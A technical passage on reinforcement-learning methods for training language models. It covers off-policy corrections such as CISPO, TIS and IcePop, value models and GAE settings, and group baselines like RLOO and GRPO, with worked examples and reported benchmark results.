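CISPO limits the size of a token's gradient but not how far the token's probability can move. A token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.5 gets no gradient from PPO but a weight of 1.5 from CISPO, so CISPO keeps raising its probability. If the advantage is negative and the ratio is 6, CISPO gives the token a smaller weight than PPO does, 4 instead of 6. Neither *MiniMax-M1* nor its successor, described in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), raises small weights, so a token whose ratio has fallen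 to 0.1 contributes a tenth of its normal gradient. Lambert describes a related method, tapered off-policy REINFORCE, that works on whole responses. It applies no correction to responses with positive rewards and limits the ratio to between 0 and 1 for responses with negative rewards.

### What capping and dropping cost

Suppose the sampler gives a rare token a probability of 1% and the trainer gives it 6%. The exact weight is then 6, which is correct on average but noisy. The token appears about once in 100 samples and counts six times, which restores its 6% share of the total weight, but the variance of the weights is 0.25. Capping the weight at 2 reduces the variance to 0.011, but the token then contributes only 0.02 on average instead of 0.06. Dropping the token reduces the variance to 0.009, but its contribution falls to zero, which is further from 0.06 than the 0.01 it would contribute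 with no correction.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, express this trade-off as a bound on the squared error of the gradient. If a method caps the ratio $k$ to give a weight $f$, the error is at most

$$b^2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[k-f]\big)^2 + \frac{b^2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]$$

where $b$ is the largest gradient a token can have and $n$ is the number of tokens, assumed independent. The first term is bias, which more data does not reduce. The second is variance. Exact weights have no bias, but in a trained mixture-of-experts model $\mathbb{E}[k^2]$ exceeded 20, compared with 1 for no correction. Tokens with $k$ above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance of $k$.

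### CISPO and the comparison of losses at scale

*MiniMax-M1* introduced CISPO because PPO's clip removed rare but important words, such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", from the gradient after the first update. These words therefore contributed nothing to most of the 16 updates on each batch. Raising the clip's upper bound, as *DAPO* does, helped less in this setting.

In a test on Qwen2.5-32B with verifiable mathematics rewards, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half the training steps. The evidence is learning curves for that one model. MiniMax-M1 was also trained with CISPO on about 25,000 general tasks, such as creative writing, with a reward model scoring the responses, but the paper does not compare objectives on those tasks.

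The largest comparison comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to develop a training recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted the pass rate $R$ on held-out mathematics problems to a curve in the amount of computation $C$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half the gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A method can learn quickly and still have a low ceiling, which a short experiment would not show.

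In these runs, the trainer could get up to eight updates ahead of the sampler. With a basic recipe and an 8-billion-parameter model, CISPO and GSPO both reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO's clipped loss, and CISPO was marginally better than GSPO late in training. Khatri and colleagues then tried DAPO's loss in the finished recipe, in a run of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings were about the same and only the slope differed, at 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO. If both curves had the same midpoint, CISPO would have made 94% of its total gain at four times the midpoint's compute, and DAPO 92%.

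Numerical mismatch may explain part of the change. The finished recipe computes the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, which brings the probabilities from the two programs closer together. In the basic recipe, this step alone raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain several times the error margin of 0.02. A clipped loss that divides by the sampler's probability counts numerical errors as policy movement, so it benefits more from accurate probabilities.

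CISPO's clearest advantage was needing little tuning. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave similar results, whereas changing DAPO's upper bound changed the performance ceiling. GSPO was also insensitive to its bounds once they were the right order of magnitude, but several GSPO runs diverged partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for a larger mixture-of-experts model.

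### Correcting the sampler mismatch

Yao and colleagues found that TIS improved training of a dense Qwen2.5-32B model. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that TIS also stabilised training when the sampler used heavily reduced precision.

*Every Step Evolves* compared IcePop with TIS and plain GRPO on a mixture-of-experts model with 16.8 billion parameters. On AIME 2025, IcePop improved a starting score of 63% by more than 14% and finished about 6% ahead of TIS in relative terms. On Ring-1T, it kept the gradients and the mismatch stable. The team used IcePop only for reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards and went back to ordinary GRPO for the later stage of training on human preferences.

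Other developers have adopted hard masks too. *GLM-5* (2026) uses IcePop without a KL penalty. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) filters out samples far from the training distribution and treats the rest as on-policy, without importance weights. Omitting the weights reduces the variance further but leaves the smaller mismatches uncorrected.

Yu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K, with three runs per method, and averaged accuracy over five mathematics tests:

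| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact mismatch ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| TIS, cap of 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

IcePop beat TIS on two models and tied with it on the third. Many of the gaps are small relative to the standard deviations across runs, which range from 0.2 to 2.5 points.

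The last row is the method Yu and colleagues propose. It addresses a weakness of fixed limits, which is that the same disagreement between programs produces a large ratio for a rare token and a small one for a common token. If the odds under the trainer are six times those under the sampler, a token with a trainer probability of 0.01 has a ratio of 5.95, but a token at 0.9 has a ratio of only 1.5. TIS and IcePop act on the rare token and leave the common one alone. Calibrated importance sampling uses a cap that depends on the trainer's probability $p$:

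$$\min\big(k_t,\ 1+\lambda(1-p)\big), \qquad \lambda = 2.3$$

This limits the two tokens' weights to 3.28 and 1.23. The placement of the cap mattered more than the number of tokens it affected. On Qwen1.5-MoE, the calibrated cap acted on 3.8% of tokens and a fixed cap of 1.13 acted on 4.3%, but with the fixed cap accuracy fell to 8.9%, below the untrained model's 28.9%. Raising small weights also reduced accuracy, to 6.0%.

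Correcting the importance weights does not help when the error is in the update ratio. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran both sampling and training in 8-bit precision with TIS. Rounding errors in $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ compounded in their ratio, and even the most accurate 8-bit format triggered PPO's clip nearly four times as often as 16-bit training. Late in training, about 70% of the wrongly clipped tokens were at the lower bound. Most came from garbled responses that training should have made less likely. Clipping removed their gradient, so garbled text spread and entropy surged. Lowering the bound from 0.8 to 0.6 stopped the surge but reduced the reward. Adjusting both bounds every 20 steps, using 16-bit probabilities as a reference, restored accuracy to roughly the 16-bit level.

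More precise arithmetic can remove much of the mismatch without any correction. In MiniMax-M1, the correlation between the two programs' probabilities was about 0.9, and the reward did not grow. Computing the output layer in 32-bit precision raised the correlation to 0.99, and training then worked. But higher precision is not always enough. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, running everything in a more precise 16-bit format gained at most 0.3 points over no correction, and practically nothing on Qwen1.5-MoE. It scored below IcePop on all three models.

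### Why staleness needs a different correction

The baseline argument explains why a mismatched sampler does harm. When samples come from the current policy, a constant advantage adds nothing to the expected gradient. When they come from another distribution $\mu$, the terms no longer cancel. At a point in the response where the expected advantage is $\bar A$, Li and colleagues write the remainder, which they call the drift, as

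$$-\bar A\,\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

Training then pulls the policy towards the sampler where a response is going well and pushes it away where a response is going badly, regardless of which tokens contributed to the result. Score centering, an earlier method, removes this drift without importance weights by subtracting the gradient of the log probability at each position, averaged over the sampler's token distribution.

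Li and colleagues tested the corrections with an 8-bit sampler and with one that kept its initial weights for all 40 steps. Training Qwen3-0.6B on fresh, matched samples gave 46.5% accuracy on Countdown.

| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Combined ratio, capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Capped ratio and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

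Centering fully corrects for the 8-bit sampler because the remaining error stays the same size. With a stale sampler, the remaining error enters the next update, which moves the policy further from the sampler and makes the next error larger. The capped ratio weakens this feedback loop, but no correction came close to matching training on fresh samples.

PPO failed because its trainer recomputed $\pi_{\text{old}}$ with the latest weights before each batch. The update ratio therefore covered only the four updates within that batch, and the clip could not limit the lag that had built up earlier. Li and colleagues' method instead measures the ratio from the sampler's weights and adds centering. After 40 steps, its divergence from a run trained on fresh samples was 1.9 times the normal difference between two fresh-sample runs, compared with 699 times for PPO.

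Importance weights also stop working once a few tokens dominate. The effective sample size, $1/\mathbb{E}[\rho_t^2]$, measures this as a fraction of the batch. On Qwen3-1.7B, training with capped weights began to go wrong at step 11, exactly when this fraction fell below one half. At that threshold, Li and colleagues' method copies the trainer's current parameters to the sampler, so part of its stability comes from updating the sampler rather than from correcting for stale samples.

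### Bounds that tighten with staleness

A trainer can also be more cautious with the stalest tokens. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, propose the staleness-adaptive trust region (SAT), which ranks the tokens in a batch by the size of their log ratio $d$ between the current policy and the sampler. For roughly the top 10%, it multiplies the width of one clipping bound by

$$\frac{1}{1+(d/q)^2}$$

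where $q$ is the 90th percentile of the absolute log ratios. Suppose $q$ is 0.05 and a good token has a log ratio of 0.1, which is a ratio of 1.105. The factor is 0.2, so the upper bound drops from 1.2 to 1.04 and the token gets no gradient. SAT tightens only the bound on the side towards which the token has moved, so updates that would bring it back still go through.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics with verifiable rewards. They sent new weights to the sampler either after every update or after every eight updates. The scores are from each run's best checkpoint on AIME 2024, averaged over eight attempts per problem.

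| Method | Every update | Every 8 updates |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.3% | 30.2%, then collapsed |
| GRPO with TIS | 31.6% | 31.5% |
| GRPO with SAT | 32.7% | 32.1% |
| DPPO | 34.0% | 32.7% |
| GSPO | 32.3% | 31.5%, then collapsed |
| GSPO with routing replay | 34.0% | 33.1% |
| GSPO with SAT | 34.2% | 32.7% |
| GSPO with SAT and routing replay | 35.8% | 34.8% |

SAT, TIS, DPPO and routing replay all prevented the late collapses. SAT's gain over GSPO with routing replay is less than two points, or about half a problem out of 30, so the evidence that SAT stabilizes training is more convincing than the evidence that it outperforms the other methods.

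SAT also gives tokens with large ratios less room, which conflicts with DPPO's reasoning for letting rare tokens reach large ratios. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the log ratio is not a measure of divergence and justify using it by its results. The conflict matters less for GSPO, where SAT ranks whole responses by their average log ratio, so a single rare token has little influence.

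## Advantages from a learned value model

The objectives above limit how much an update can change the policy, but none of them specifies how to estimate the advantage. PPO usually estimates it with a value model, a second network that predicts the reward still to come from any point in a response.

### Building and training the value model

A value model is a language model whose output layer produces a single number instead of next-token probabilities. According to *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), the trainer usually builds it by copying the fine-tuned language model, or the reward model if there is one, and replacing the output layer. The output at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so one pass over a finished response gives a prediction at every token.

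RLHF trainers have usually initialised the value model from the reward model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of the early work on summarising Reddit posts, does this because it improves the first policy updates. *Tulu 3* (2024) initialises the value model from a general reward model even when the rewards are verifiable.

Training is a regression. At each position, the trainer compares the prediction $V_\phi(s_t)$ with a target $\hat V_t$ and minimises the squared difference:

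$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat V_t)^2\big]$$

The simplest target is the response's final reward. Even if each target is only 0 or 1, a prediction of 0.6 gives the smallest error when 60% of the responses that pass through similar points turn out correct. In RLHF, as Lambert notes, the target is normally the return after KL penalties. The trainer applies the penalty to each token, so every token has a small positive or negative reward, and the last token also receives the score. The examples below omit the penalty.

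### The one-step error and GAE

With $\gamma = 1$, the one-step error of a token is its immediate reward plus the change in predicted value:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The value after the last token is zero. If the predictions were exact, $\delta_t$ would be the token's true advantage. A trained network makes errors, so it may be safer to look further ahead and rely on the prediction $k$ tokens later:

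$$A_t^{(k)} = r_t + \dots + r_{t+k-1} + V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed averaging over all these lookaheads, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ for each extra token. The average simplifies to a weighted sum of one-step errors, known as GAE:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

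A trainer computes it from the end of the response backwards, using $A_t = \delta_t + \lambda A_{t+1}$.

Suppose a response has three tokens and a final reward of 1, and the value model predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.9 before the third. The one-step errors are 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

| Token | Value before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
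|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.395 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At $\lambda = 0.95$, the second token's advantage is 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.395, and the first token's is 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.395, or about 0.475. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, so each token's advantage is the final reward minus the value before that token. At $\lambda = 0$, each token's advantage is its one-step error, so the second token gets the most credit.

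Suppose the prediction of 0.6 after the first token is wrong and the true value there is 0.4. If the prediction of 0.5 for the prompt is correct, the token's true advantage is −0.1. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is always +0.1. Because of this bias, training makes the token more likely even though it lowers the chance of success, and more samples do not remove the bias. At $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 0.5 when the response succeeds and −0.5 when it fails. With a 40% success rate, it averages to the true advantage of −0.1, but its variance is high, with a standard deviation of 0.49.

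An error in the value model's prediction *before* the token causes no bias at any $\lambda$, because that prediction is only a baseline. Errors in later predictions do cause bias, except at $\lambda = 1$, where those predictions drop out of the estimate. Schulman and colleagues point out that a $\lambda$ below 1 adds bias only if the value model is inaccurate, whereas a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 biases the gradient even if the value model is perfect.

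### Why λ = 0.95 fails on long responses

The usual setting, $\lambda = 0.95$, comes from work on simulated robots and video games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. In RLHF the score arrives at the end, and its weight in a token's advantage shrinks by 5% for every token between that token and the end. In the summarisation experiments, responses had 53 tokens, so the first token's advantage still included about 7% of the score directly. After 1,000 tokens the weight is $0.95^{1000}$, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. The advantage of an early token in a long solution therefore consists almost entirely of changes in the value model's predictions over the next few dozen tokens.

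That would be harmless if the predictions were good, but many trainers use the same $\lambda$ to compute the value model's targets, by adding the GAE advantage to the old prediction. The targets for early tokens then consist almost entirely of the value model's own later predictions, and information about the actual reward spreads back to those tokens only over many updates.

Initializing the value model from the reward model makes the problem worse. Reward models train only on the score at the last token, so their outputs at earlier positions have no reliable meaning. For a summary ending in "leave me alone?", *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports outputs of −4.63 after "leave", −3.93 after "me", −1.83 after "alone" and 0.24 after the question mark. If a value model starts with these outputs, the last three tokens get one-step errors of 0.70, 2.10 and 2.07, although nothing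 shows that they were better than the policy's usual choices.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced a failure of PPO on competition mathematics to initializing the value model from a reward model. Reward models tend to give lower scores to less complete text, so the initial values rise along the response and nearly every token appears to be an improvement. These false gains add up, giving the earliest tokens the largest advantages. Responses became much shorter and accuracy fell as soon as training began, even though the reward came from an answer checker and did not depend on length.

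### Value pretraining and separate values of λ

Yuan and colleagues made two repairs. The first was value pretraining, in which they froze the policy before training it, sampled responses from it and trained the value model on their actual rewards. The loss falls quickly at first, which they interpret as the value model learning the right range, and then slowly, as it learns which tokens are promising. Both stages matter for the policy's later accuracy. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy on AIME was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The value model may have begun to overfit by 150 steps.

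Their second repair, decoupled GAE, uses $\lambda = 1$ for the value model's targets and a smaller $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. The split makes sense because regression averages out noise in the targets, whereas noise in the advantages directly affects the policy update. With both repairs, Qwen2.5-32B reached 41.9% on AIME, compared with 5.6% for ordinary PPO. Accuracy was 34.3% with a policy $\lambda$ of 0.9, 41.3% with 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1.

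Yuan and colleagues also argue that an arbitrary value model adds no bias to the policy gradient under this scheme. But their derivation removes only the value prediction made before the token. When the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, later predictions remain in the advantage, and their errors bias it. The improvement from 29.4% to 41.9% shows that accepting this bias can be worthwhile.

### Adapting λ to the length of the response

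A fixed $\lambda$ also treats short and long responses differently. At 0.95, the weights in GAE add up to about 20, so the estimate looks roughly 20 tokens ahead whether the response has 50 tokens or 10,000. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, make this window a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the response's length $H$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

With their setting of $\alpha = 0.05$, $\lambda$ is 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000, and the window grows from 50 tokens to 500. They combined this with the two earlier repairs and several other changes, trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics with verifiable rewards, and then removed one component at a time:

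| Configuration | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate values of λ | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| VAPO in full | 60 |

Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60 to 61, so these gaps are too large to be noise between runs. However, the gaps are not additive. Every other component relies on usable value predictions, so almost none of them help without value pretraining.

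Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) show in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that, under VAPO's formula, the final reward's weight in the first token's advantage approaches $e^{-1/\alpha}$ in long responses. The weight no longer depends on length, but at $\alpha = 0.05$ it is $e^{-20}$, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is practically zero. The advantages of early tokens therefore depend on the value model, and VAPO works because training that model with $\lambda = 1$ ties its predictions to real rewards.

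Later work keeps more of the final reward. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) uses $\alpha = 0.4$, which leaves the first token about 8% of that reward. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) tests a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.999888, which leaves 40% after 8,192 tokens. This small change from $\lambda = 1$ significantly improved the reward on a mixture of reasoning puzzles with checkable answers. Earlier comparisons often tested only 0.95 and 1, so they missed the values in between, where relying slightly on the value model may help most.

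### How well value models predict

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the accuracy of a value model's predictions. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on competition mathematics, stopped its solutions at intermediate steps, and had the policy finish each one 256 times. The share of correct endings gives the true value to within about 0.03. At best, 65% of the value model's predictions came within 0.05 of this share. The model gave some hopeless partial solutions high values and some promising ones low values. Its errors grew towards the end of solutions, where the text differs most from the training data.

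PPO needs to know which steps are better than others, and here the results were worse. Given five possible next steps from the same point, the value model picked the best one about as often as chance would for most of training. Yet it looked healthy by the standard measure, explained variance, which is

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

for rewards $R$ and predictions $V$. It ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect. A network can score well on this measure by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, without being able to compare two steps in the same solution.

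VinePPO estimates values by sampling instead of using a value network. It samples nine continuations from the policy at the start of each reasoning step and uses their average reward as the value estimate at that point. The advantage of a step is the difference between successive value estimates, and every token in the step shares it. These estimates are unbiased but noisy. At a true value of 0.5, the average of nine samples has a standard error of 0.17, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.24. Most steps change the chance of success by far less than that, so the method relies on averaging over many responses.

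VinePPO still outperformed PPO on both mathematics datasets and with both models. Each iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's with the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with the 1.1-billion-parameter model, but VinePPO needed far fewer iterations and reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 and 3 times faster, respectively. This speedup may not hold for longer solutions. If a response has 10 equal steps, generating nine continuations from each adds about 50 times the response's length in text. With 100 steps, it adds about 450 times the length.

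Those tests used checked answers. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) studied learned preference rewards instead, measuring how well a reward model can tell which of two responses people prefer from the first half of each. Seven ordinary reward models were right 84% to 94% of the time on full responses but only 48% to 60% on first halves, where guessing gives 50%. This confirms that a reward model is a poor starting point for a value model in chat as well as in mathematics.

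Nikulkov addresses this by adding two loss terms to the reward model's training. One pulls the output at each position towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the output at the next position. They have the same form as value targets with $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, respectively. In a model with 32 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on half-responses from 60.1% to 88.9% with no drop in accuracy on full responses. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached only 63.5% on half-responses.

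### Repairing the usual recipe

Qi and colleagues argue that much of the trouble lies in how trainers implement value models. They used a standard PPO implementation to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so any failure to reach nearly full reward would indicate a fault in the training. PPO collapsed, and replacing its clip with DPPO's limit on probability changes fixed this at $\lambda = 1$. Training became unstable again at $\lambda = 0.99$, when errors in the value model could reach the policy, so they used that setting as a stress test for further changes.

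One fault was that the value model could predict impossible rewards. An ordinary output layer can produce any number, even when every reward is 0 or 1. Qi and colleagues pass its output $z$ through a function that stays within the known range:

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\Big(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\Big)$$

Venkatraman and colleagues achieve the same when rewards are either 0 or 1 by training the value model as a classifier that predicts the probability of success.

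Another change was to use the final reward as the value target, as Yuan and colleagues had done. The experiment also showed that explained variance is informative only when measured against actual rewards. When it was measured against targets that contained the value model's own predictions, it rose almost to 1 while the policy's training remained unstable.

Qi and colleagues also stopped normalising advantages. Many implementations subtract the batch's mean advantage and divide by its standard deviation. Once the policy solves nearly every problem, the true advantages are close to zero. If the batch's standard deviation is 0.01, dividing by it makes the advantages 100 times larger, and prediction noise then affects training as much as a large, real advantage would. Subtracting the mean can also turn a small positive advantage into a negative one.

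On 40,300 mathematics problems, the resulting method, Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), beat a baseline that already used length-adaptive $\lambda$ and final-reward targets. Bounding the predictions still helped there, while leaving the advantages unnormalised made only a modest difference. BPCO also learned faster than the baseline on open-ended prompts, where a language model scored each response against a written rubric. This setting is closer to chat than mathematics is, but the judge has written criteria, whereas a reward model has to learn its criteria from human preferences.

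### Giving the value model hidden information

The value model is used only during training, so it can receive information that the policy will never have. For example, to judge a half-finished Sudoku, a value model normally has to work out whether the grid can still be completed, but if it is given the solution, it only has to compare the two grids. Venkatraman and colleagues call a value model with such extra input a privileged value function.

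It might seem that the answer would leak into the policy and distort its training. At $\lambda = 1$ it does not, provided that the extra information $z$ is independent of the next token once the text so far is given. The expectation then splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_t,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_t,z)\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\big] = 0$$

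for a given state $s_t$. The second factor is zero, as with any baseline. A reference answer meets the condition because it exists before the policy writes anything. Other responses to the same prompt also qualify, along with their rewards, because the policy samples them independently.

The value model's inputs for estimating a token's advantage should not include later tokens of the same response, the response's reward or any feedback on it, because these can depend on that token. In the extreme case, a value model that received the response's own reward would predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

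The guarantee is weaker when $\lambda$ is below 1, as in BPCO, because the value model's predictions also replace part of the reward. In that case, the gradient is unbiased only if the predictions are exact.

Venkatraman and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 1, so the hidden information could help only by reducing noise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on reasoning puzzles, on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and on Sudoku, all with verifiable rewards. The privileged value model beat the ordinary one in all four comparisons. The gain was largest on Sudoku and smallest on the puzzles with eight responses per prompt, and the improvement in explained variance followed the same order. On the program tasks, the hidden information was the other three responses and their rewards, so the method does not require a reference solution.

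More accurate predictions from the value model do not always produce a better policy. In Qi and colleagues' test on 1,460 problems, giving the value model the answers sped up training, but accuracy on new problems peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting. On the larger dataset, the answers helped throughout. With rubric rewards, showing the value model the rubric raised explained variance but did not improve the policy.

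Self-distillation also uses hidden information. A copy of the policy receives the answer, and the policy learns to imitate the copy's token probabilities. This method can use feedback on the finished response, which a value model must not receive. However, *Privy to the Foil* (2026), which proposes another privileged value model, points out that the imitation targets may conflict with maximising the reward. The policy may also learn to imitate reasoning that only makes sense to someone who knows the answer.

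Venkatraman and colleagues designed TETHER to guard against a poor value model, such as one at the start of training. Its baseline is a weighted average of the value model's prediction and the mean reward of the other responses to the prompt. If the prediction is 0.7, the mean is 0.5 and the value model's weight is 0.4, the baseline is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58. The weight starts at zero, and after each batch the trainer adjusts it to whatever would have predicted the rewards best. The trainer applies the new weight only to the next batch, so that no response's baseline depends on its own reward. TETHER beat the ordinary value model on all four tasks in its test.

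### Memory and compute

A value model is usually as large as the policy and needs its own optimiser state. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory required at 112 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters, about as much as training the policy itself requires. A value model also adds a forward pass to compute its predictions and a forward and backward pass to train it. In the experiments by Venkatraman and colleagues, each run with a value model used two machines with eight H200 GPUs each, in addition to the two to four machines needed without one. Giving the value model hidden information adds little to these requirements unless the information is long.

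Nikulkov used a single model as both reward model and value model in PPO with learned preference rewards. This cut peak GPU memory by 27% and time per step by 19%, with no loss in the quality of the trained model.

A value model can work with a single response per prompt. This matters most when generating responses takes a lot of compute or when there is only one response, as in a live conversation. Wei and colleagues found that value models were worth using mainly when compute budgets were small.

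## Advantages from comparing answers to the same prompt

If the policy answers each prompt several times, we can estimate advantages without a value model. The group's average reward estimates how well the policy does on that prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus that average. This avoids storing and training a second network, but it requires more sampling and gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

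The main methods differ in a few arithmetic details. The table shows three of these methods applied to the same group of four answers, whose rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 6.

| Method | Advantage | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Reward minus the mean of the other three | −2.67 | −1.33 | 0 | +4 |
| Dr. GRPO | Reward minus the mean of all four | −2 | −1 | 0 | +3 |
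| GRPO | Reward minus the mean of all four, divided by the standard deviation (1.87) | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0 | +1.60 |

### Leaving one answer out

RLOO compares each answer with the others in its group of $G$:

$$A_i = R_i - b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

The answer with reward 6 has an advantage of 4 because the other three rewards average 2. The answer with reward 1 has an advantage of −2.67 because the other three average 3.67.

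This baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The policy samples the answers independently, so $b_i$, which contains only the other answers' rewards, is independent of answer $y_i$. The expectation of its contribution therefore splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[b_i]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big] = 0$$

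The second factor is zero, as it is for any baseline. Each answer's term therefore has the expectation $\mathbb{E}[R_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)]$, which is the policy gradient, and the average over the group has the same expectation. The proof works for any group of two or more answers.

Subtracting the mean of all the answers breaks the independence, because an answer's own reward is now part of its baseline. A high reward raises the mean it competes against, which makes its advantage smaller. Fortunately, every advantage shrinks by the same factor. The rewards add up to $R_i + (G-1)\,b_i$, so the mean $\mu$ is that sum divided by $G$, and

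$$R_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

With four answers, the factor is 3/4, which turns RLOO's 4 into 3 and its −2.67 into −2. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and noted that it matches RLOO up to a factor of $G/(G-1)$, which the learning rate can absorb. This holds when all groups have the same size. If one prompt gets two answers and another gets 16, Dr. GRPO multiplies their RLOO advantages by 0.5 and 0.94, so the prompt with two answers loses almost half its weight relative to the other.

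In practice, the methods also differ in parts of the objective unrelated to the baseline. As Lambert notes, RLOO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before computing advantages and does not clip, while GRPO adds the penalty to the loss separately and uses PPO's clipping. A trainer can still combine RLOO's advantages with clipping.

### RLOO against PPO in early RLHF

RLOO became known in RLHF through experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues in 2024, when PPO with a value model was the standard choice. They used learned reward models to train Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), and to train both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) dialogues. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers, which for HH were the answers people had preferred. The table gives the win rates.

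| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, average of past rewards as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient, value model as baseline | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

RLOO with four answers beat PPO by 10 to 32 points, but comparing answers explains only part of that gap. On Llama, a plain policy gradient that still used a value model as its baseline closed 20 of the 32 points. PPO's advantages also depended on the value model's predictions for later tokens, which seems to have caused much of the gap. In a separate test on Llama, PPO's reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ dropped from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0.

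The PPO runs also look unusually weak. On HH, the Llama model trained with PPO wrote answers averaging 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four answers. Such short replies from a dialogue model probably mean that training went wrong, so a better-tuned PPO might have come much closer to RLOO. GPT-4 was the only judge, and Ahmadian and colleagues did not check its judgments against human ratings or study how much the models exploited the reward model.

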